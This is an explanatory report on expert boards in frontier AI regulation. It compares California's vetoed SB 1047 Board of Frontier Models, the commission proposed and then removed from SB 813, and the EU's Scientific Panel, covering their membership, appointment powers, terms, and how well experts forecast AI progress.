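# Expert boards for frontier AI regulation: who sits on them and what they may decide

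## What a frontier AI board is and what it would decide

A frontier AI board is a standing public body with a legal role in technical decisions about the most capable AI models, such as which developers a law covers and how outsiders audit them. Legislators propose such boards because the right answers change faster than statutes do, and because few people in a legislature or state agency know the subject well. The running example here is the Board of Frontier Models in California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so the board never met. The bill's text is still detailed enough to show what the board's members could and could not have done.

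### Frontier models, compute and thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term overlaps with "foundation model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a California bill, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks.

A developer needs to know before training starts whether the law applies, so "among the most capable" is a poor legal test. The California bills instead count training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make the model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers commonly estimate the total in advance by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments)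 in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data comes to about 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to do this at its theoretical maximum. Real clusters run well below that maximum, so training takes longer.

A compute threshold uses this count to determine which models a law covers. In the final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a new model was a "covered model" if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. For fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data, the thresholds were at least 3 ×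 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. The bill's safety provisions applied in full to developers above these thresholds and to no others.

Compute measures what goes into a model and is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis for a hearing on June 18, 2024, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the threshold. It acknowledged that better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model capable of catastrophic harm, and that 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless. In either case somebody would have to change the threshold, and much of the argument about frontier boards is about who that should be.

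### Audits, regulations and guidance

In a third-party audit, an outside firm or institution examines a developer and reports what it finds. The audit in SB 1047 would mainly examine the company's conduct rather than test the model for dangerous abilities, although an auditor would presumably read the results of such tests. Each year, the developer of a covered model had to hire an auditor and give it access to unredacted material. The auditor would then write a signed report on the developer's steps to comply, any failures to comply, and the company's internal controls.

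The rules for auditors can be binding regulations or guidance. A regulation has the force of law, and whoever breaks it can face a penalty. Guidance sets out what an agency considers good practice, and its readers may depart from it. SB 1047 gave guidance some legal force by requiring developers to "consider" what was issued by the Government Operations Agency, the existing state agency that oversees much of California's internal administration. A developer could depart from the guidance, but only after considering it. The agency's regulations were binding on auditors. The Attorney General could seek civil penalties from an auditor who violated them intentionally or with reckless disregard, up to $10 million in total for related violations.

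### Advising, approving and deciding

An advisory body gives opinions that another authority is free to disregard. The European Union's Scientific Panel of independent experts, for example, advises the AI Office and can alert it to a model that may pose a systemic risk.

An approving body votes on rules that somebody else has written. In California, for example, state agencies draft building standards in their own fields, and the Building Standards Commission must approve them before they enter the state code. This power is in effect a veto. The body can reject a bad rule, but its only way to get a better one is to tell the drafters what it would accept.

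A deciding body writes and adopts the rules itself, as the California Air Resources Board does with limits on vehicle emissions.

A bill's drafters do not always make clear which of these they intend. When California legislators considered a seven-member AI commission in 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was unclear whether the commission's standards would be advice, de facto regulatory benchmarks or conditions for complying with other laws. The complaint, recorded in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), has some force. Who sits on a board matters rather little if its standards are only advice, but if courts and regulators treat them as benchmarks, the members are making rules without the usual rule-making procedures.

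### How SB 1047's board took shape

SB 1047 did not include a board when Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an early version, describes a new Frontier Model Division inside the California Department of Technology. The division was to review developers' yearly certifications, advise the Attorney General on possible violations and issue safety guidance.

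The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the board in June. Its amendments gave the division two new powers, to accredit auditors and to adjust the compute thresholds. The committee acknowledged in its analysis that the division would now determine both who fell under the law and how strictly the law applied to them. It therefore placed a five-member board over the division to "supervise and direct" it. The Governor would name three members and the legislature two. The committee hoped that including several perspectives in the leadership would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias". The amendments also moved the division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency.

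The board began as a check on a regulator that had just become more powerful. The same June amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

The California Legislature removed both the accreditation scheme and the certificate in the July 3 version. Developers would still hire an auditor every year from 2028, but the division could issue only best-practice guidance for the audits. The division kept its power to issue regulations on the compute thresholds, under the board's "direct supervision".

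The larger change came in mid-August, when Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the removal among several amendments that some observers thought weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that stakeholders had worried about excessive institutional overhead. The amendments therefore moved the division's three most important responsibilities to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. They kept the board and expanded it from five members to nine, adding expertise in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and AI safety. They also restored the audit power by replacing optional guidance for auditors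 with binding regulation.

Calvin, writing as an advocate, described the board as remaining in place to oversee the agency's work on SB 1047, but the final text gave it a narrower role. The agency would issue regulations and guidance, which needed the board's approval "before taking effect". Unlike the June board, which could have told the division what to draft, the August board had no division to direct and no stated power to draft anything. Its members would have had more expertise between them but less control over which proposals came before them.

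The Assembly passed this version on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. Newsom vetoed it a month later over the bill's broader approach rather than the design of the board.

### One rule, from draft to developer

The example below uses the compute threshold to show how the final arrangement would have worked. The procedure comes from the bill, but the figures for the new threshold and the developer are invented.

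Suppose that in 2026 the Government Operations Agency concludes that models trained with well below 10^26 FLOP have become dangerous, and drafts a regulation lowering the threshold for new models to 5 × 10^25. The bill requires the agency to issue its first regulation updating the thresholds by January 1, 2027, and a new one every year after that. In setting them, the agency must consider how much compute went into covered models already identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable a "critical harm". The term covers mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, and harms of similar gravity. The agency must also consider comparable federal thresholds and take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

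The Board of Frontier Models then votes on whether to approve the draft. Some of its nine members are chosen for their expertise and others for the community they come from. The bill set no deadline, quorum or required majority for the vote. The original 10^26 figure stays in place until a first regulation takes effect, so a delay by the board would preserve the existing rule.

Now take a developer planning a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with computing power that costs $120 million. Under the original definition the model falls below the compute threshold and the developer has no duties. Once the board approves the regulation, the same run produces a covered model. Before training begins, the developer must:

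- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- build the capability to shut it down fully;
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General.

Before release, it must assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, keep records of the tests, and put safeguards in place. After that, it must undergo the annual audit, provide a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. For a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty can reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or $12 million in this case. For later violations, it can reach 30 percent, or $36 million.

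If the run had cost $80 million, the board's vote would not have affected this developer. The statute set the cost threshold at $100 million, and only the legislature could change it, apart from an annual adjustment for inflation.

The board would also have no role after the vote. Developers would send their documents to the Attorney General, who alone would decide whether to sue. The bill did not allow the board to examine a particular model or forbid its release. Some of the bill's critics feared a licensing regime, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already denied in June that the bill created one. The final text supports the committee's view, at least as far as the board is concerned. The board's power lay in the definitions and audit rules that every later step depended on.

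### After the veto

California has since passed two frontier AI laws, neither of which created a board. SB 53, Wiener's 2025 bill, relies on transparency. It requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. An earlier version of the bill also required audits, but the enacted law does not.

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, came closer. As it stood in June 2026, the bill would have created the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, the seven-member body the Chamber of Commerce objected to. The commission was to write standards for AI audits and set the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI developers or models. Legislators amended the bill three times in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), before the Assembly passed it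 by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate agreed by 39 to 0. By then the bill no longer included the commission. Under the signed text, the Government Operations Agency designates the IVOs itself after consulting working groups, and developers do not have to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces this text, though its summary still mentions the commission. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

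Legislators elsewhere have also drafted bills without boards. Illinois' SB 315 would require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and refers auditors to generally accepted auditing standards. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO for checks twice a year.

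As of October 2026, no law in force in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union gives a board the power to make or approve binding frontier AI rules, and Congress has not created such a board. EU law provides for a panel, but its role is advisory, and the European Commission makes the binding decisions.

| Body or law | Legal status | Members | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Frontier Models (California, SB 1047) | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | 9 | Approving |
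| SB 53 (California) | Law since 2025 | No board | Department of Technology advises the legislature on definitions |
| AI Standards and Safety Commission (California, SB 813 as of June 2026) | Removed before final passage | 7 | Disputed: advice or regulation |
| SB 813 as signed (California) | Signed September 9, 2026; effective January 1, 2027 | No board | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs |
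| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025; effective January 1, 2027 | No board | Oversight by an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Passed the legislature by May 2026; the governor had signaled he would sign | No board | None given to a board; developers hire auditors |
| Scientific Panel (EU AI Act) | In law | Up to 60 | Advising |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Great American AI Act) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | No board | Would license IVOs |

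## Seats, appointments and terms

Legislators who set up a board decide what its members must know, which groups they come from and who picks them. An expert seat goes to someone with knowledge of a specified field, such as cybersecurity, and a constituency seat goes to someone who represents a group, such as industry or workers. SB 1047 relied mostly on expert seats and SB 813 mostly on constituency seats, while the European Union set up separate bodies for experts and interest groups.

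### SB 1047's nine seats

In the final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature listed nine members, who would have taken office from January 1, 2026.

| Seat | Kind | Appointer | Senate confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the open-source community | Constituency | Governor | Yes |
| Member of the AI industry | Constituency | Governor | Yes |
| Expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Expert | Governor | Yes |
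| Expert in AI safety | Expert | Governor | Yes |
| Expert in cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Expert | Governor | Yes |
| Two academics with expertise in AI | Expert | Speaker of the Assembly | No |
| Two members with no stated qualification | Open | Senate Rules Committee | No |

Five of the nine seats were expert seats and two were constituency seats. The Senate Rules Committee could have given the other two to anyone who met the bill's independence rules. Experts would therefore have had a one-vote majority, or a larger one if the committee also chose experts.

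The list follows other parts of the bill. The experts in weapons and cybersecurity match two of the bill's critical harms, and the AI safety expert matches a third, grave damage by a model acting with little human oversight. The academics, the industry member and the open-source member (someone from the community of developers who publish their work for others to use and modify) come from groups that the Government Operations Agency had to consult about the compute thresholds. The agency also had to consult government bodies, but they got no seat. The drafters apparently wanted people who could tell whether the agency had understood the dangers, plus a few who would notice if a rule was unworkable.

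The seat requirements still leave gaps. No seat requires knowledge of how to measure training compute, although the board would have voted every year on a compute threshold. The two AI academics might have had that knowledge, but their seats are described broadly enough to admit a specialist in robotics or AI ethics. The weapons seat requires expertise in chemical, biological, radiological "or" nuclear weapons, so a nuclear physicist with no knowledge of pathogens could have filled it.

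The bill describes those in the constituency seats as members of their communities rather than representatives, and it forbids everyone on the board to seek or take instructions from others. An open-source developer could have drawn on that community's experience when voting but could not have acted as its delegate. A ban on financial interests in regulated companies would also have reduced the number of people eligible for the industry seat.

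### SB 813's seven seats

The audit standards of SB 813's commission were to cover AI systems in general, not only frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the commission's seven seats as of June 16, 2026, and the changes Senator McNerney had agreed to make. Those changes entered the bill on July 2.

| Seat | Kind | Appointer in June | Appointer in July |
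|---|---|---|---|
| Business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Constituency | Governor | Governor |
| Business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Constituency | Governor | Governor |
| Academic with experience researching AI safety | Expert | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Constituency | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers | Constituency | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
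| Accountancy | By office in June; constituency in July | None: president of the California Board of Accountancy, or a designee | Governor |
| Attorney General, or a designee | By office | None | None |

In June the list had four constituency seats, one expert seat and two seats that came with another public office. The accountancy seat in the July list is harder to classify, because its holder needed experience of assurance work on AI and technology systems, as an expert might, but also had to represent "the accounting and auditing profession". If it counts as a constituency seat, the July list had five constituency seats, one expert seat and one seat that came with another public office. On either count, only one member had to know anything about AI safety research.

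The business seats were open to companies that merely deploy AI. A bank and a small medical practice could have filled both, leaving no frontier developer on the commission. (A company with exactly 100 workers would have qualified for neither.)

McNerney's reasons for this mix appear in the bill's findings, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813: Independent verification organizations* (2026). According to the findings, consensus-based standards have built safety and public trust in other industries, and economic, legal, workforce and public-interest perspectives are needed alongside technical ones. The commission was meant to let the groups affected by a standard agree on it. For outside technical help, the bill required it to convene working groups and set up a process for independent experts to submit their own standards. The California Chamber of Commerce still doubted that any seven people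 could cover so many fields.

### The EU's sixty experts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the Scientific Panel's working rules, allows up to 60 members. The Commission decided to appoint the full number. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for specialists in at least one of eight fields:

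- evaluating what models can do and how they tend to behave;
- methods of risk assessment;
- technical safeguards and risk management;
- misuse, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- AI companies' own security, including protection against theft of models;
- emergent risks, such as deceptive behavior and loss of control;
- measuring training compute and verifying companies' figures.

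Applicants also needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact. The Commission did not reserve seats for any field, so the balance between fields depended on whom it appointed. All 60 seats are expert seats as this report uses the term. The rules exclude anyone employed by or under contract to an AI provider.

Interest groups sit on a separate body, the Advisory Forum. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced on June 1 that the Commission had appointed both the panel and the forum, whose members come from industry, civil society and academia. Several EU agencies and standardization bodies have a permanent role in the forum. The split lets the panel concentrate on technical questions, but its members do not have to settle their differences with the companies and citizens affected by their advice, whereas SB 813's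 commissioners would have had to.

Nationality is the main restriction on who gets a place. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must be nationals of the European Economic Area, which consists of the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. That leaves at most 12 places for nationals of all other countries, including the United States, Britain and China. Each of the 30 EEA countries should have at least one national on the panel and may have no more than three.

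The European Commission's membership list is close to these limits. By nationality, 49 members are from the European Economic Area, one more than the minimum. The other 11 are two each from Canada, Britain and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three. Every EU country has at least one national on the panel, but Liechtenstein has none. The rules permit this if no qualified person applies or if the country quota would leave a field of expertise uncovered.

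Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) but not to the European Economic Area (EEA), so its national does not count toward the four-fifths minimum. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) applies that minimum to "EU/EFTA/EEA nations", which is slightly too broad.

All members sit in a personal capacity, so a Maltese member does not represent Malta. The country rules therefore differ from constituency seats, although they limit the Commission's choice of experts. This probably does little harm, since a country with few specialists needs to supply only one. The Commission must also seek gender balance as far as possible and, between equally qualified candidates, prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

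### Who controls the votes

Under SB 1047, the Governor would have appointed five of the nine board members. If a simple majority was enough, those five could have approved a regulation without any votes from the legislature's four appointees. The Governor would also have had influence over the drafting, because staff at the Government Operations Agency would have drafted the regulations and the Governor appoints the secretary who heads it. The Governor could have influenced the board's administration as well by appointing its executive officer.

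The legislature's four appointees could not have made a full board reject a draft without the vote of at least one of the Governor's appointees. If one of the Governor's seats was empty, the remaining eight members could have split four to four, and the draft would have failed. The board could plausibly have caught a technical mistake by the agency, because an expert appointed by the Governor has no obvious reason to defend a bad number. It would have been a weaker check on a Governor determined to move the threshold, particularly because members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them.

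Senate confirmation would have somewhat limited the Governor's control over the board. The Senate could have refused any of the Governor's five nominees, but the Governor would then have chosen the replacement. The Senate Rules Committee would have picked two other members, so senators would have had some say over seven of the nine seats.

The same concern came up two years later over SB 813. The June version would have let the Governor appoint five of the seven commissioners. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, offered to support the bill if the legislature could appoint "a meaningful share" of the commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Encode argued that no single branch of government should have undue influence over a body whose standards would affect the public, industry and government. McNerney agreed to give the Speaker and the Senate Rules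 Committee one appointment each.

That change took two appointments from the Governor and, on its own, would have left the Governor with three of the seven seats. In response to other stakeholders, McNerney made a separate amendment that replaced the president of the accountancy board with an accountant appointed by the Governor. This gave the Governor four seats, a majority.

Encode won a role for the legislature, but the Governor's four appointees (two business representatives, an accountant and an academic) could still have carried a vote on their own, even if the Attorney General sided with the members for civil society and workers. The bill also did not require Senate confirmation, so the legislature could not have influenced the Governor's choices as it could under SB 1047.

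| Body | Seats | Appointed by the executive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's board, June 2024 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| SB 1047's board, final text | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| SB 813's commission, June 2026 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| SB 813's commission, July 2026 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 | 60 | 100% |

California's drafters seem comfortable with giving the executive a narrow majority. SB 1047 also planned a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Secretary of Government Operations would have chosen eight of the members, again 57 percent, and the legislature's leaders the other six.

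In the EU, the Commission chooses every member of the panel. This would seem to strengthen Encode's objection, although the Commission doesn't need to pack the panel to avoid advice it dislikes, because it can disregard that advice. It might still prefer members who are unlikely to raise awkward alerts. The public call, the published declarations of interest and the nationality rules make it harder to select members this way, but none of them lets another institution appoint members.

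### Terms, chairs and staff

| | SB 1047's board | SB 813's commission, July 2026 | EU Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | None fixed; at most eight consecutive years | Four years | Two years |
| Reappointment | Not needed within the eight years | Allowed, with no stated limit | Allowed, with no stated limit |
| Confirmation | Senate, for the Governor's five | None | None |
| Chair | Not specified | Not specified | Commission appoints one on the panel's recommendation |
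| Staff | Executive officer, whom the Governor may appoint | Not specified | Secretariat from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre |

A member who joined SB 1047's board at the start and served the full eight years could have voted on about eight annual rounds of regulations, and so could have remembered why an earlier threshold failed. Since the limit applied to consecutive years, a former member could apparently have returned after a break. SB 813's commissioners could have stayed indefinitely if their appointers kept reappointing them.

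All terms on the EU panel run from June 2026 to June 2028, so the Commission could replace many members at once, though renewals would preserve some continuity. If a member leaves early, the Commission can choose a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants who were not appointed. Short terms suit a field where expertise quickly goes out of date, but members who want to stay need the Commission's approval every two years.

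Neither Californian bill specified who would chair the meetings or set the agenda. In the EU, the panel votes to recommend a chair and vice-chair, and the Commission appoints them for terms that can be renewed only once. According to the European Commission, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. The chair has some practical influence because the Commission must consult the chair when it assigns members to tasks.

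When part-time experts rely on others to prepare papers, staff may matter more than the chair. Under SB 1047, the executive officer was to be the board's "administrative head" and carry out all functions needed to discharge its responsibilities, though the Governor could dismiss the officer at will. The EU panel gets its secretariat partly from the AI Office, the body it advises, and needs the secretariat's agreement for its rules of procedure. SB 813 provided no dedicated staff. The Assembly committee suggested that McNerney tie the commission more closely to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which was to house it, or let working groups draft individual standards for the commissioners to consider.

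Pay also affects what members do. Under the European Commission's rules, panel members receive a fee for tasks the AI Office requests. They may start work on an alert about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but the rules then cover only travel and subsistence expenses.

### The effect of size

A nine-member board with one seat per specialty depends heavily on each member. If the weapons expert on SB 1047's board had resigned or fallen ill, the other eight members might have been unable to judge whether a draft reflected the biological risks. The EU panel is large enough to have several people in each field, and the Commission can add specialists at the next round of appointments without amending a statute.

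Sixty people cannot easily draft a document together, so the EU rules divide them into small teams. For a given task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. The whole panel comes in for the more serious steps:

- Three members can ask for a hearing with outside stakeholders, which the chair may then request from the secretariat.
- Twenty members, a third of the panel, must agree before a rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain information from an AI company.
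- Thirty-one members, a majority, must agree before the panel can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, known as a "qualified alert".

After that, the AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request or alert. If it asks for more information, the submission counts as incomplete until the information arrives. Finding 31 votes takes longer than finding the five that would have made a majority on SB 1047's board. The panel's rules may provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline, which could shorten the wait.

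The EU's selection process was also slow. Applications closed on September 14, 2025, and the Commission announced the members more than eight months later, on June 1, 2026. Once in place, the panel could meet at fairly short notice. A special meeting on October 9, 2026 covered the monitoring of models, AI systems that improve themselves, and incidents in which people lost control of models. The announcement of the meeting is good evidence that the panel can take up new dangers, but not of how fast its 31 members would agree on an alert.

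Small boards avoid most of this coordination, but only if the appointers fill the seats promptly and somebody else does the technical drafting. SB 1047's board could have left the drafting to the agency. SB 813's seven commissioners would have had to develop the standards themselves, with help from working groups, and for far more kinds of AI.

### How SB 813 lost its commission

The commission was part of SB 813 for less than eight months. In 2025 the bill would have had the Attorney General designate the private bodies that certify AI models. McNerney's amendments of January 5, 2026 gave that task to a new commission. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses wrote at the time that the Government Operations Agency would establish it. According to the version history at CalMatters, the commission could at first designate IVOs, charge them fees and adopt regulations. The June amendments moved it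 to the Business and Consumer Services Agency and removed its power to adopt regulations.

The seat list that Encode had helped to change was provisional. If another bill, AB 1709, created an e-Safety Advisory Commission, the commission would have taken over the work and the seven seats would never have existed.

SB 813 reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July. The committee placed it on the suspense file, which is for bills with significant costs to the state, and passed it with amendments on August 13. Further amendments on August 24 removed the commission. LegiScan lists these as "author's amendments", meaning they came from McNerney rather than from a committee vote. The next day BSA, a trade association for software companies, wrote that the amendments "appropriately remove" the commission and the plan for the state to write its own safety standards.

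Neither the legislative history nor the amended text gives a reason for the removal. BSA's letter shows that the software industry welcomed the decision, but not why McNerney made it. He may have been responding to opposition, since the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet had both objected to the bill, or to concerns about cost, given the bill's time on the suspense file. Both explanations fit the timing. If he hoped to win over the industry, he only partly succeeded, because BSA still considered a state framework for IVOs premature.

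The Government Operations Agency took over the commission's work on IVOs. By January 1, 2028, it must set the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an IVO. McNerney dropped the minimum and advanced safety standards from the bill, so no one took over the job of writing them.

The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not specify the number of participants, their terms or who selects them, and it gives them no vote on the agency's decisions. Accountants had their own seat in July, but further amendments on August 26 removed them even from the list of groups for the agency to consult.

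The legislature's two appointments lasted less than eight weeks. The Governor would have named four of the seven commissioners and now oversees the agency that makes the decisions. The legislature receives a report on the working groups' findings.

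## Why expert membership matters, and its limits

Under the signed version of SB 813, an agency must consult AI safety experts. Supporters of expert boards want these experts to have votes. Some of their arguments support that, while others show only that someone other than the legislature should write the rules.

### The case for expert members

One argument for expert boards is that they can update technical standards quickly. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 813, warned that technical requirements in a statute could be obsolete before anyone implements them. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July 2026, the group praised the bill for giving the work to a standing body that could keep its standards up to date.

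The worry is reasonable, because AI capabilities can advance faster than legislatures amend statutes. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, tracks the longest software tasks that the best model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that this record was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. It had risen to 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8, when METR added a preview of a new model from the AI company Anthropic.

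But this is an argument for delegation, since an agency staffed by generalists could also change a number every year. SB 1047's procedure would not have been especially quick either, as the first update to the compute thresholds was due 28 months after the legislature passed the bill. SB 813 originally required its commission to review its standards at least once a year. Senator McNerney agreed to change this to "regularly", because a commission with a growing number of standards might otherwise have spent all its time reviewing them.

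A better reason for having experts is that government needs to understand evaluations, which test what a model can do, including whether it has dangerous abilities. Developers run many of these tests themselves and write up the results, so someone in government has to be able to tell whether a result is reassuring or the test was badly designed.

SB 1047's board would have had difficulty using this skill. The bill let the Attorney General demand the unredacted versions of developers' safety protocols and audit reports but gave the board no such right. Its experts might have had to vote on audit rules without seeing the confidential material that auditors would examine. The argument applies better to the EU's Scientific Panel, whose members can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a company.

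Different dangers also call for different specialists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 for mandatory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. SB 1047 had seats for experts in the first three but none for an expert in automated AI research, though one of the academics might have known the subject. A list of seats in a statute can go out of date, as a compute threshold can, and SB 1047 gave neither the agency nor the board power to change the list.

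Supporters can also argue that people will trust a qualified body more readily and that its decisions will be easier to defend. This might have mattered under SB 813. McNerney's July amendments would have made an audit under the commission's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. A court would presumably have given the audit more weight if the people behind the standard knew the subject and had explained their choices. However, the public may reasonably distrust even a distinguished expert who has money in the regulated companies.

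### What each specialist could judge

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) did not assign questions to particular seats, and all nine board members would have voted on every regulation. But the final text contains several questions that a generalist would have struggled to answer.

An expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons can help the board set the compute threshold, which depends partly on which existing models could enable a critical harm. The bill excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If a covered model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP correctly answers hard questions about growing a pathogen, its score alone doesn't show whether the answers remove a real obstacle or repeat a textbook. A biologist who knows this kind of work has to judge that, and therefore whether the model is a reason to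 lower the threshold.

The cybersecurity expert could judge a draft rule for auditing protections against model theft. Developers must protect their models against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who may spend months inside a network. A draft might let auditors confirm only that the company has a written security policy. Someone who has defended a power grid against such attackers would know whether this is enough or whether auditors should also look for evidence from simulated break-ins.

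The AI safety expert could help, for example, with the rule on how auditors check a developer's tests. The developer's safety protocol must explain how its tests deal with later changes to the model, including the removal of safeguards. But a company could test only the finished product, with every safeguard on, and describe the remaining risk in a paragraph. The expert could say how easily an outsider might remove the safeguards from that type of model, and whether auditors should look for tests of the model without them.

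The two AI academics could judge the fine-tuning threshold, which started at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. They could use empirical research on training methods to assess whether a smaller run of 10^25 FLOP could give an existing model a dangerous new ability. Members who cannot follow that research would have to rely on the agency's answer.

The agency could hire such people as staff. The main difference is that a superior can overrule a staff expert without anyone outside the agency hearing about it, whereas a board member can vote no. That vote is only one of nine, and the other members may understand the dispute no better than legislators would, so a biologist's seat is useful only if they are willing to listen.

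### Can a small board know enough?

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 813 partly because it thought a small expert commission was unrealistic. It argued that "No seven individuals" could be expected to evaluate technical standards, audit methods and risk assessments simultaneously across fields including healthcare, financial services, transportation, education and scientific research. It noted that established standards organizations bring together thousands of experts in specialized committees over many years.

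The Assembly committee suggested adding staff or having working groups draft the standards. McNerney agreed to require consultation with outside bodies where appropriate, and to have the commission follow existing audit standards as far as practicable, so it would not have had to write everything from scratch.

These changes would have reduced the commission's workload but done less to fill the gaps in its knowledge. If a working group of hospital engineers drafts a standard for medical AI, seven commissioners without medical training must still decide whether to adopt it. They would probably rely on the group's reputation, which would give much of the power to whoever picked the group.

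The Chamber's preferred model also has a weakness, because its process takes many years and frontier AI changes in months.

A narrower scope is a better reply to the Chamber's objection. SB 1047's board would have dealt with a small number of very large models and a short list of catastrophic harms. It would never have had to decide whether an AI system reads X-rays accurately. The catch-all for other harms of similar gravity could have raised questions in fields that nobody on the board knew. Even so, nine people could plausibly have understood weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control well enough to recognize when they needed outside help. The objection is convincing against SB 813's commission but fairly weak against SB 1047's board.

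### How well experts predict AI progress

An expert who understands today's models well may still be wrong about next year's. This matters because a threshold stays in force until the next update, and before then developers may release models that nobody on the board had seen when it voted.

The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict events. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. For comparison, it also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

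In the panel's fourth survey, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, experts forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

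The miss looks a little less dramatic when counted in problems. According to a comment appended to the post, 33 percent meant five of 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, but between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems AI models could collectively solve.

In the spring of 2026, the institute asked the panel to predict METR's 80 percent measure for the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. A result of 3 hours and 6 minutes came out on May 8, while the survey was still open. The experts could still prove right, but a further gain of 18 minutes would take the record to their year-end figure, with more than seven months left.

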